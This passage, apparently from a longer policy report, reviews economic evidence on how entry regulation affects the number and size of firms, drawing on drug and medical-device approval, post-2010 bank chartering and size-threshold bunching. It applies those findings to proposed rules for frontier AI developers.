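Counting new corporations doesn't show whether an industry ends up with more firms, because it can lose as many as it gains. Fisman and Sarria Allende looked instead at the number and size of establishments (plants or other places of business) in each industry. They measured natural barriers to entry by turnover, the sum of the entry and exit rates, in American manufacturing between 1963 and 1982, taking high turnover to mean that an industry was easy to enter. They give petroleum refining and tobacco as examples of industries with very high natural barriers. They combined the turnover figures with United Nations industry data for 1990 and the registration costs collected by Djankov and colleagues, which include the value of the founder's time. The combined data covered 36 countries.

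Their equation has the same form as the one above, with turnover in place of the American entry rate. The coefficient was −1.379 for the log number of establishments and +0.595 for their log average size. Costly registration was therefore associated with fewer and larger establishments, more strongly in industries with low natural barriers.

To show the size of the effect, they compare Singapore, where registering cost about 21% of a year's income per person, with Peru, where it cost about 53%. The two costs differ by 0.40 in logarithms to base 10. Turnover was 0.20 higher in industrial machinery than in paper. Moving from Singapore to Peru therefore reduces the number of machinery establishments relative to paper establishments by

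0.20 × 0.40 × 1.379 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. The gap in average size narrows by 4.8%. When Fisman and Sarria Allende allowed for the possibility that income itself affects high-turnover industries differently, the first coefficient fell to −1.000, which would make the 11% about 8%. This is a modest effect for a cost two and a half times as high.

The unadjusted averages for the richer countries show a similar pattern. High-turnover industries had 3.4 times as many establishments as low-turnover ones where entry rules were light, but only 2.1 times as many where rules were heavy. Part of this difference arose because low-turnover industries had more establishments in the heavily regulated countries, which the rules are unlikely to have caused. The regressions remove such national differences, but they then share the limitation that Klapper and colleagues acknowledge. They establish that the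 effect was larger where natural barriers were low, but the conclusion that entry rules had little effect where barriers were high also relies on the model.

Firms may also have changed only their form on paper, for example by running three businesses as one company to save on registration. That would not change how much they could charge. Fisman and Sarria Allende found that operating margins in low-barrier industries were relatively higher in countries with heavy rules, by a few tenths of a percentage point in the Singapore and Peru comparison. The result was not significant in the simplest regression for all countries, but it was when they controlled for income or looked only at the richer countries.

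They also considered whether causation might run the other way, with concentrated industries lobbying for barriers. They got similar estimates for richer countries when they used only the differences in rules explained by legal tradition and political system. A weakness is that they used rules from 1999 to explain the state of industries in 1990. Igan, Mirzaei and Moore (2018), in *How do Regulations of Entry and Credit Access Relate to Industry Competition?*, avoided that problem by using rules and outcomes from the same period, 2004–10. In 28 manufacturing sectors across 64 countries, they too found that costly entry rules were associated with higher margins in industries with naturally high entry.

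The rules also affected how industries grew. Over the 1980s, the number of establishments in industries with good prospects rose at a compound rate of 2.6% in richer countries with light rules and 0.4% in those with heavy rules. Regressions for the same countries show that existing establishments grew faster where rules were heavy, and that total industry growth was about the same either way. So the rules seem to have changed who supplied the extra output more than they changed the amount.

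### How far this carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has very high natural barriers to entry, so these results suggest that safety rules will deter few developers if compliance costs little relative to the other costs of entry. Registering a business in Peru cost about $1,270, including the founder's time. That is 0.003% of the investment in a hypothetical $50 million plant, and is unlikely to stop anyone from building one. The invented $2 million compliance team from earlier sections would add 2% to $100 million of other fixed costs, a share roughly 800 times as large. The studies support comparing a rule's cost with the natural cost of entry, but not assuming that any rule is harmless in an expensive industry.

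Much also depends on how the market is defined. Official statistics generally group frontier developers with other software and computing businesses, many of which are cheap to start. Computer services is one of the two industries in which Klapper and colleagues found the strongest effect. But a rule that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations affects the part of the industry that is hardest to enter, at least until cheaper computing lets smaller firms train models above the threshold.

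The growth result is less reassuring for AI than the result on the number of firms. Fisman and Sarria Allende did not limit the growth result to industries with low natural barriers, and demand for AI is growing very fast. A rule could leave the present number of developers unchanged and still cause existing companies to meet most of the new demand. But the comparison covered manufacturing industries with many establishments, and the result may not hold for a market with a handful of developers.

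AI compliance costs also differ in kind from registration costs. A company registers once and pays much the same whatever its prospects, while most AI duties recur and several start only above $500 million in revenue. Fisman and Sarria Allende also tested labour regulation, a recurring burden, and found no sign that its effect differed in industries with low natural barriers. Klapper and colleagues found that strict labour laws reduced entry in labour-intensive industries relative to others. So a recurring rule may deter entry most where firms are most exposed to it, whether or not the industry is otherwise easy to enter. For an AI developer, exposure might depend on how many models it releases or how dangerous they are.

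Finally, the United Nations data count establishments rather than companies, so a manufacturer with ten factories counts ten times. The number of establishments can therefore fall while the number of companies controlling the industry stays the same. At the frontier of AI, the concern is the number of separate companies. An average loss of 11% across many establishments is also a poor guide to whether one of five developers will leave.

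### Counting restrictions in American law

Registration is a single requirement, but AI developers may face a growing number of rules. The economist Michael Mandel has compared the accumulation of rules to throwing pebbles into a stream, where one makes no difference but a hundred can dam it. Marginal Revolution's *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018) uses his comparison to introduce a test of the idea on American data.

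Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, test whether federal regulation is related to the rates at which new establishments open and jobs appear and disappear. They measure regulation in each industry annually with RegData, a database that counts binding words such as "shall" and "must" in the Code of Federal Regulations and uses text analysis to estimate which industries each part of the code concerns. They tried a variety of models for 1999–2011 and found no significant relationship between regulation and these measures of business dynamism. They conclude that rising federal regulation cannot explain the long decline in dynamism.

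Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, used the same database but counted small and large firms separately. A 10% increase in restrictions on an industry was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no similar change in the number of large ones. This association was stronger after several years of regulatory growth, which fits Mandel's idea.

The two findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If the 0.5% figure held for larger changes, doubling the restrictions on an industry would reduce its small firms by about 3.6%. That loss could be real and still account for little of a long national decline. The studies also measure different outcomes. The number of small firms can fall through closures, mergers or growth into a larger size class even if the rate of new openings stays the same. Both studies rely on associations, and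 a change in technology that favours large firms might also lead regulators to write more rules.

The warning from Chambers and colleagues is more relevant to AI because they separate small firms from large ones. But a count of restrictions is only a rough measure of cost. A duty to put a contact address on a website and a duty to obtain approval before releasing a model may each add one "shall" to the count, however much they differ in cost. The database used in both studies also covers only federal regulations, so the California, New York and Illinois laws would not appear in it.

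## Drug and medical device approval

Under premarket approval, a company cannot sell a product until a regulator approves it. Some bills in Congress would require this for frontier AI. The United States has required it for new drugs since 1938 and for the riskiest medical devices since 1976. Economists have studied how entry changed when these requirements became stricter or lighter.

### The 1962 drug amendments

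A 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a new drug on safety grounds. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which ended automatic approval. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to file animal results and a plan before testing it on people. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), put the average approval time at 7 months before the amendments and 27 months from 1967 on, though they call the data crude.

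Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), compared the sources of new drugs before and after the change. The table counts only compounds not previously sold in the United States. The shares of innovation are weighted by each drug's sales in its first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
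| Four most innovative firms' share of innovation | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

We would expect part of the fall from 51 firms to 23 even if the law treated all firms alike, because when new drugs become rarer, more firms go five years without one. The number of drugs per successful firm also fell, from 4.6 to 3.3. The four largest firms' share of innovation is better evidence, because we would not expect a uniform decline to raise it. That share doubled, but only in the last period, when there were so few new drugs that a handful of best-sellers could have caused the increase.

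The same four firms' share of total sales hardly changed within the decade because older drugs kept selling despite the shift in who was innovating. In AI, a new model can displace an old one within a year or so, so a similar shift would probably affect sales much sooner.

Grabowski and Vernon think large multinational firms coped better because they could finance longer development and sell a drug abroad while waiting for the FDA. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs on sale in Britain had reached the American market first. By 1972–74, 64% had reached Britain first or were still unavailable in the United States.

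Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure how much of the decline the law caused. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs responded to earlier demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then forecast how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the entire shortfall to them.

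As Grabowski and colleagues point out, that shortfall also includes the effect of anything else that made new drugs harder to develop. Researchers might have used up the easiest opportunities during the productive 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of what Congress did. Advances in toxicology were making safety tests more expensive, and companies might have adopted many of these tests voluntarily to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

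The FDA at first argued that the decline was an illusion, because the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same, but the evidence for this is weak. Peltzman compared ratings from three groups of experts, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. New drugs' share of total sales also fell from 20% to 5.5%, so the missing drugs included some that many patients would have used.

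### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from the other explanations. Thalidomide had affected Britain directly, and British drug companies had access to the same science. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

They measured research productivity as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in a country for each million dollars of earlier research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 it fell from 0.232 to 0.039 in the United States, a factor of 5.9, and from 0.408 to 0.144 in Britain, a factor of 2.8. If American productivity would otherwise have followed the British path, the amendments explain the remaining factor of

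5.9 / 2.8 ≈ 2.1.

A regression gives a similar answer:

ln(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂.

Here N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending about five years earlier, and D is 0 before 1962 and 1 afterwards. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years since. The coefficient on T₂ comes from Britain, where productivity fell by about 15% a year. The amendments therefore multiplied the research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation gave factors as low as 1.8.

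Grabowski and colleagues consider these estimates conservative because Britain's own rules became stricter in 1963 and British firms developed many drugs with American buyers in mind. Both would have lowered British productivity, making the effect of the American law look smaller than it was.

But the comparison could also overstate the law's effect. Using Britain as a control removes only the influences the two countries shared. If American firms had used up their best research opportunities faster than British ones, or had moved sooner to expensive trials for fear of lawsuits, the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of the law. Most of the divergence came immediately after 1962, which fits a change in the law but would also fit a stronger American reaction to thalidomide. The British figures include only two years from before the reform, and adding more later years would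 still leave only one reform and one comparison country.

A higher average cost also does not show which firms bore it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends as the control but estimated the effect separately for firms with different research budgets. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest had only moderate losses and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern, although it can arise even if no firm lobbied for the rule.

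Comparing firms by size also weakens some rival explanations. A shortage of research opportunities could have produced this result only if it affected small firms much more than large ones. Rising trial costs, however, could easily have affected small firms more, because a trial costs roughly the same whoever runs it. Thomas's finding therefore still depends on the assumption that, apart from the law's effect, trial costs rose at about the same rate in both countries.

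### Devices that moved to a lighter class

Medical devices offer a better test, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types of device but not for similar ones. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A company with a Class III device generally has to support its application with clinical evidence. For a Class II device, it usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For most Class I devices, it has to do little more than register its facility.

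*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites average FDA-related costs of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device. Both figures come from an industry survey of 204 mostly young companies. They may overstate compliance costs, since the companies had an interest in showing that regulation was expensive and would have done some of the testing anyway. By the survey's figures, FDA-related costs make up about 80% of the $94 million total cost of bringing a Class III device to approval.

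In the Cournot model, that is enough to matter a great deal. If the other $19 million stays the same, moving from Class III to Class II cuts the fixed cost from $94 million to $43 million. The number of firms plus one then rises by

√(94/43) − 1 ≈ 48%.

Rogers estimates the actual effect by difference-in-differences, which takes the change among device types that moved to a lighter class and subtracts the change over the same years among similar types that did not. For example, the FDA announced in 1994 that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, but left extended-wear lenses in Class III. If entry into the two markets would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens afterwards measures the effect of the move.

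The study covers 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II and a larger group that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compares them with three groups: types that treat similar conditions, types with similar earlier levels of patenting and entry, and types that the FDA reclassified later. All of these are American products, so changes in US courts, the economy or medical practice are less likely to distort the comparison than in the 1962 studies.

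The results could still be biased if the FDA relaxed the rules just when a technology was about to grow quickly. Rogers found no sign of this in the decade before the changes, when the reclassified types and their comparison groups followed similar trends. The timing was also hard to predict, as the contact lens decision took about ten years. The main Class III analysis leaves out changes that companies had petitioned for, since a company could time its petition to suit an upcoming product launch.

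The table gives the main results for each device type, using the study's preferred comparison groups.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| New firms submitting devices to the FDA | From 0.07 a year, up 600% | No comparable data |
| New firms filing patents | From 3.9 a year, up 164% | From 7.5 a year, up 72% |
| Established device firms entering | From 0.28 a year, up about 490% (FDA submissions) | No clear change (patents) |
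| Prices of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, but hospitalizations may have risen | Lower than expected from the comparison group |

### How to read the entry and price figures

The 600% increase starts from a very low base. Before the change, each device type attracted a new firm about once every 14 years, compared with about once every two years afterwards. Across all 12 types, this is a rise from roughly one new firm a year to six. The slides for an earlier version of Rogers's study reported a tenfold rise, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

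Companies that had already submitted other devices to the FDA also entered much more often after the change. Newcomers made up 20% of entrants before it and 23% after, which suggests that the strict class kept out established device companies almost as much as new ones. The increase in submissions still varied with a firm's experience, which Rogers measured by the total time it had previously spent waiting for approvals. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced firms and 50% among the most experienced, though the least experienced started from a lower base.

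The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that even a neutral regulator can approve an experienced firm's products faster, because the firm knows what the regulator expects and the regulator knows the firm. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of Europe's rules for medical software, also identifies lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle, especially for start-ups.

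Company size was unrelated to experience in Rogers's data and had a separate effect, with the smallest third of listed companies increasing their patenting most. Most new entrants were not large companies under other names. In a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was a subsidiary.

The 72% increase after devices moved from Class II to Class I is measured by firms filing patents, because most Class I devices need no submission that would show who sells them. Some of those firms may never have brought a product to market.

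The price result is also less certain than it first appears. The coefficient on the logarithm of price is −0.32, a fall of 27%, but it measures what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that used the devices, not the price of the devices. Only 15 device types had usable data, with two years of prices from before the change. Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures. Matches by human coders, which covered 48 device types, gave a coefficient of −0.14, a fall of about 13%.

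Prices did not fall after devices moved from Class III to Class II, even though entry rose by a larger percentage. Class III devices differ more from one another than hospital beds or ventilator tubing do, so a new seller may offer a better device instead of a cheaper one. Patents filed after these moves were cited more and had higher market values, which supports that explanation.

Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), reports significantly more entry and lower consumer prices for generic drugs, which are close to identical, after the United States eased their approval in 2017. In his model, cheaper generics discourage the development of new drugs, but consumers gain more from the added competition than they lose.

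### Safety, and why the devices were old

Serious adverse events fell among devices that moved from Class II to Class I, relative to the comparison group. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The starting rate was only 0.14 a year per device type, so the estimated reduction mostly means that reports rose less than in the comparison group.

Legal liability may explain the result. FDA clearance used to give Class II manufacturers some protection against injury claims, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved most at large firms, which have the most to lose in court, while a small firm can escape a large award through bankruptcy. The devices affected by a 2015 reform had already lost that protection, and their safety did not improve. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, though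 the premiums would be another cost of entry.

The safety evidence for moves from Class III to Class II is less reassuring. In the preferred comparison, hospitalizations rose by about three a year for each device type, from 0.25 before the move. The other two comparisons gave similar but statistically insignificant increases. These are counts, so wider use of the devices could explain some of the rise. Only three of the 12 types had data on use, which was too few to check this.

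These results all concern established products. The FDA places new kinds of device in Class III by default and moves them to a lower class only after experience has clarified their risks. Rogers therefore compares well-understood devices under strict and light rules, and cannot show what would have happened if new kinds of device had never faced strict approval.

Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II made its adverse events more serious on average if the type was less than about 30 years old, and less serious if it was older. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. Frontier AI models are much younger than either threshold, and researchers are still discovering how they fail. But patenting after moves out of Class III also increased most for younger device types, so strict approval may suppress innovation most in the products whose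 risks are least understood.

Removing a rule may also have a more sudden effect than introducing one. Some companies already had devices in development or on sale in Europe and could submit them as soon as the American requirements eased. A new rule would not cause an equally sudden fall, because firms already in the market would have spent much of their entry cost.

### The cost of being first

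An approval process can also put the first firm in a new market at a disadvantage. Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that the first firm in a category of high-risk device spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than the second. Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that the first product tended to be approved slightly faster.

The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Stern's thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), an earlier version of the work, describes implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA already understood these devices when it created new categories for later designs, yet the first device in each new category still tended to be delayed. The delay seemed to depend more on whether companies knew what to submit and reviewers knew how to assess it. After the FDA published formal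 guidance for nine categories of heart device, approval times fell by about six months, or around 40%. The sample included only 15 applications made after guidance came out, and the FDA may have chosen to write guidance for devices that were already becoming easier to assess.

At an annual cost of capital of 11.5%, the pioneer's extra 7.2 months cost about 7% of the money needed to bring a high-risk device to market. In return, the pioneer had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years. A well-funded company might accept that trade-off when a start-up could not. Stern found that small private firms without a larger parent made up 7–17% of pioneers in heart devices but 14–23% of followers, depending on the definition. As expected, their share was always higher among followers, but the difference was at best weakly significant.

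Longer assessments also leave patented devices less protected time on the market, because a patent runs from the date of filing, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of Europe's stricter device rules. The review cites a model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%.

Not all of Stern's results suggest that AI regulation would favour incumbents. If Congress created an approval process for frontier models, the first applicants would probably be the current leaders. They would bear the cost of working out with the regulator what an application should contain, and later entrants could copy what worked. This benefit to later entrants depends on the regulator publishing its criteria. If it settled them privately with each applicant, the leaders would keep what they had learned to themselves.

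### When more testing leaves buyers better off

The studies so far mostly count the products that approval requirements keep off the market. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town also measured the value of the information that testing produces, in a study of coronary stents, small tubes that hold a heart artery open. They explain in the LSE Business Review that the United States required a large randomised trial, while Europe often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group.

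European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe almost a year earlier. But only 20% of the devices sold just in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of those approved in the United States. The published trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only devices and 1,313 for the US-approved ones. Recruiting and following the additional patients took about nine more months.

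Four out of five stent models sold in Europe never reached the United States, but they accounted for only 23% of European use. A count of products therefore overstates the loss of choice. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would have done best with trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than its old rules required, which would have raised the total benefit to buyers and sellers by 3–7%. Doctors and patients would have had fewer stents but known much more about them. In their model, abolishing European testing would have shrunk the market significantly, because doctors are reluctant to adopt devices of unknown quality.

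European doctors also used American trial results, so Europe would have lost 6.4% of its benefit if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level. An AI developer evaluated in one jurisdiction could similarly help buyers elsewhere by publishing the results.

The stent result depends on tests that predict how a device will perform in patients, and Grennan and Town warn against carelessly extending it to other products. There is no agreed equivalent of a trial that counts heart attacks for testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon or would behave differently once in use. AI safety tests also mainly protect people other than the buyer, so they may increase demand less than device tests do.

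### Which AI rules resemble premarket approval

Strict device approval deters entry because a company has to produce expensive evidence and cannot earn anything from the product until the regulator approves it. AI rules combine these two burdens differently.

| Rule | Must release wait for permission? | What the developer must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting in the three states | No | A basic report on each model and reports of incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
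| Illinois audit from 2028 | No | An annual outside audit, for large developers |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | No | Evaluations and risk assessments |
| Proposed approval before release | Yes | Whatever evidence the regulator requires |
| Proposed waiting period | No permission, but release or further training must wait | Possibly nothing more |

The state laws most resemble the rules for Class I devices, whose makers must register their facilities and report serious harm. Rogers found that entry increased after approval requirements eased, but this is weak evidence of how the state laws will affect entry, because a developer can publish the required documents and release its model the same day. The Illinois audit costs more but does not stop a release either.

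The European duties are closer to drug and device approval because they require testing. The code of practice also resembles the Class II route in one respect, since it lets a company skip outside evaluation if a similar model has already proved safe enough. This would help an entrant that could point to a competitor's model, but it would help incumbents instead if developers knew too little about other companies' models and could in practice rely only on their own earlier ones.

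Requiring approval before release would be the real equivalent of Class III, though its effect on entry would still depend on training costs. Suppose approval cost an AI developer $75 million, the survey's figure for a Class III device. In the Cournot model, the number of firms plus one would fall by about 24% if the developer's other fixed costs were $100 million, but by only about 4% if they were $1 billion.

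Higher training costs do not reduce the effect of a delay in the same way. A waiting period with no testing of the model would impose much of the burden of premarket approval without producing the information that made longer stent trials worthwhile.

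## Banking after 2010 and studies of size thresholds

Before a new bank in the United States can serve customers, it needs a charter, which is a licence from a state or federal regulator, and deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. None opened in 2012, and only one opened in 2013.

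The collapse coincided with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis. At a Senate hearing in 2013, Senator Pat Toomey blamed the growing regulatory burden for the lack of new banks. But interest rates, the economy and banking technology were changing at about the same time.

### Consolidation before and after the crisis

The number of American banks began to fall long before Dodd-Frank. The country had 12,000 to 13,000 independent banks between 1960 and 1980 and fewer than 7,000 by 2000, according to *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015). Much of this fall followed the removal of limits on branching. For most of American history, banks could not open branches in other states, and some states also restricted branches within their borders. States began to relax these limits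 in the 1970s, and Congress removed most of the rest in 1994. Stronger banks then bought weaker ones and gained economies of scale. The old limits had sheltered thousands of small banks from competition, so in this case lighter regulation led to fewer firms.

After the crisis the decline had a different source. The number of banks fell by 836 between 2007 and 2013, or 14%, yet banks left the industry at about the same rate as before. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the lack of new banks. They simulated what would have happened with a normal rate of entry and found a fall of only 269, so the missing entrants account for

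(836 − 269)/836 ≈ 68%.

A new rule could produce this pattern, because incumbents have already paid much of their entry cost and entrants have not, but so could anything else that lowered the expected profits of new banks. The collapse is unusual for how long it has lasted. New charters also fell sharply in the early 1990s, to 25 in 1994, but soon recovered.

### Dividing the blame

*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) is the best-known attempt to separate the causes. Low interest rates were a plausible cause because an established bank still collects interest on loans it made when rates were higher, while a new bank has no such loans and holds more of its money in assets that earn the current short-term rate. The correlation between that rate and new banks' interest margins was 0.92, compared with 0.27 for large incumbents.

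They used almost 118,000 observations, one per county per year between 1976 and 2013. About 97% had no new bank. Their model estimates how the number of new banks depended on local population and income, interest rates and earlier banking laws. It also includes a term that switches on in 2010 to capture any lasting change that began that year. They could then predict how many banks would have opened nationally under each combination of economic conditions and the 2010 term. The bottom right figure follows from multiplying the two reductions.

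| Predicted new banks a year | Economy of 2006 | Economy of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the 2010 term | 136 | 34 |
| With the 2010 term | 9 | About 2 |

The weaker economy and lower interest rates alone reduce the predicted number of new banks from 136 to 34, a fall of 75%. The 2010 term alone reduces it from 136 to 9, a fall of 94%. These add up to more than 100% because either cause could have deterred the same founder. If the economy is counted first, it removes 102 banks and the 2010 term removes 32. In the opposite order, the 2010 term removes 127 and the economy about 7. The often-quoted 75% is therefore the fall that would have happened without new rules, and it doesn't mean that the rules could explain at most 25%.

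The 2010 term includes the effect of Dodd-Frank, any lasting change in how investors saw the risks of banking, and any extra effect of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0% to 93% of the decline. They also found that established banks' expansion into new areas fell sharply in the same years. Rules that applied only to new banks cannot explain that drop, but rules for all banks could.

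McCord and colleagues doubted that low interest rates were the main cause. Banks' net interest income after the crisis was about the same as after the 2001 recession and higher than after the recession of 1981–82, yet many more banks opened in both earlier recoveries. Later events support their view. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate above 5% in 2023 and community banks' income rose markedly, but only nine banks opened that year.

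Adams and Gramlich's model predicts the same number for a healthy economy when the 2010 term is included. The exact match is a coincidence, but it suggests that the term mostly measures something lasting. Regulation and technology are therefore more likely explanations than near-zero interest rates and the pessimism that followed the crisis, which were temporary.

Jones and colleagues favour technology as the explanation for the decline in new banks. Online banking lets an established bank serve distant customers without a branch, which leaves fewer places where a new bank would face little competition. Their model, which covers 1960–2023, predicts 182 new banks a year under average conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in private investment in information technology lowers that number by 88. The same increase in the capital that new banks raise before opening lowers it by 57, and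 the same increase in the number of pages in the Federal Register, a rough measure of all federal regulation, lowers it by 34.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has one national figure for each of 64 years, and technology investment grew through most of the period. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as the accumulated body of banking rules. When Jones and colleagues added the share of customers using digital banking, technology investment was no longer significant.

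They also estimate what deregulation might achieve now. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts 16 new banks a year. Reducing Federal Register pages and opening capital by one standard deviation each would add 13. (Their conclusion gives five or six, but multiplying the separate effects they report gives about 13.) Twenty-nine new banks a year would be a large improvement on nine, but far below 185.

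### Compliance cost and bank size

Compliance plausibly burdens small banks more for their size. McCord and colleagues cite a survey of community banks by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, in which median compliance staff rose from one person to two in the three years after Dodd-Frank. If the second person costs $80,000 a year, that is 0.24% of the $33 million in assets held by the average new bank in Adams and Gramlich's data, and nearly a fifth of that bank's interest margin. The same cost is 0.06% of assets for the average incumbent with less than $1 billion in assets and less than 0.001% for the average larger bank, though a larger bank would probably have to hire many more people.

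Banks' accounts do not show a matching increase. At banks with less than $1 billion in assets, noninterest expenses hardly changed relative to assets between 2007 and 2013. The accounts do not list most compliance costs separately, so savings elsewhere may have hidden an increase.

Jones and colleagues show that smaller community banks have higher overheads per dollar of assets. Those overheads include premises, computers and ordinary staff as well as compliance. Higher overheads give small banks a reason to merge even when the rules do not change, which is consistent with the decades of consolidation before 2010. A new compliance cost adds to that reason, but not every later merger should be attributed to it.

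Estimates for larger banks vary even more. One survey put the annual cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9% of bank profits and another at 1.8%. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, suspect that banks exaggerate such figures to win lighter rules. But when they compared the accounts of banks above and below one of the law's size thresholds, they found no significant increase in legal, audit or staff costs at the larger banks. That comparison misses costs not recorded as expenses, such as having to hold more capital, and it misses the banks that avoided the rule by staying small.

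### From bunching to a cost

Alvero and colleagues estimated the cost of regulation from what banks gave up to avoid it. Under Dodd-Frank, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, accept a cap on debit card fees, report to a new consumer protection agency and set up a risk committee. Above $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan for its own failure. If these requirements were expensive, some banks that would otherwise have been slightly above a threshold should have stayed just below it.

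Turning that excess of banks into a cost takes four steps:

1. Estimate how many banks there would be at each size without the line. Bank sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in size.
2. Measure the distortion near the line. Before Dodd-Frank there were 1.09 banks with assets of $10–11 billion for every bank with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42.
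3. Find the marginal bank, which would be equally happy to shrink to the threshold T or to stay at its preferred size X and obey the rule. Banks that would otherwise be between T and X make up the excess at the line, so a larger excess implies a larger X.
4. Calculate how much profit the marginal bank would lose by shrinking. This must equal the cost of crossing the line, or the bank would not be indifferent.

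The last step needs a model of profit. Alvero and colleagues assume that a bank must offer higher interest to attract more deposits, so a bank that shrinks has fewer assets but earns more on each. If its margin at size X is m, its margin at size T is m(1 + ln(X/T)). Suppose that crossing the line costs a share c of profit. The marginal bank is indifferent when

(1 − c) × mX = m(1 + ln(X/T)) × T,

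which gives

c = 1 − (1 + ln(X/T)) × T/X.

At the $10 billion line, they estimate that the marginal bank would have had about $11 billion in assets. The formula then gives

c = 1 − 1.095 × 10/11 ≈ 0.4%.

Their more precise estimate is 0.41% of annual profit. The $50 billion threshold adds 0.11%. For a $50 billion bank, the total is about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each.

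The marginal bank gives up 9% of its assets to avoid a cost of 0.4% of its profit. As with the fringe firm in the earlier Cournot example, a small cost causes a large cut in size, so bunching can be obvious on a graph even when complying with the rule costs little.

Several checks support the estimate. Banks did not bunch below the $10 billion and $50 billion regulatory thresholds before 2010, or below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion.

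Alvero and colleagues then used a model of the whole industry to estimate the effect on the number of banks, and found a long-run fall of only 0.18%. This doesn't rule out Dodd-Frank as a cause of the collapse in entry, because bunching reveals only the costs that begin at a size threshold. A requirement that applies to every bank from its first day gives no bank a reason to stay below $10 billion. Examples include the higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations for new banks, which the FDIC extended from three years to seven in 2009.

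The model also predicts that banks with more than $50 billion in assets gain market share, even though they face the strictest rules. In the model, medium-sized banks limit their growth to stay below the size thresholds, and fewer small banks enter because they may have to meet the rules later. A threshold that puts the heaviest duties on the largest firms can therefore increase their market share.

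Some banks may respond by merging. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2026), a think tank critical of such thresholds, notes that Congress did not index the $10 billion threshold for debit card fees, which now covers roughly 130 institutions. In a longer paper, ICLE argues that banks near a threshold merge to spread fixed compliance costs over more assets. If so, the gap above a threshold reflects both banks that stayed below it and banks that merged past it, and each merger removes a competitor.

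### The French 50-employee rule

French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of the payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. Large layoffs also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that the number of firms drops sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* contrasts this with the United States, where the distribution of firm sizes has no such break.

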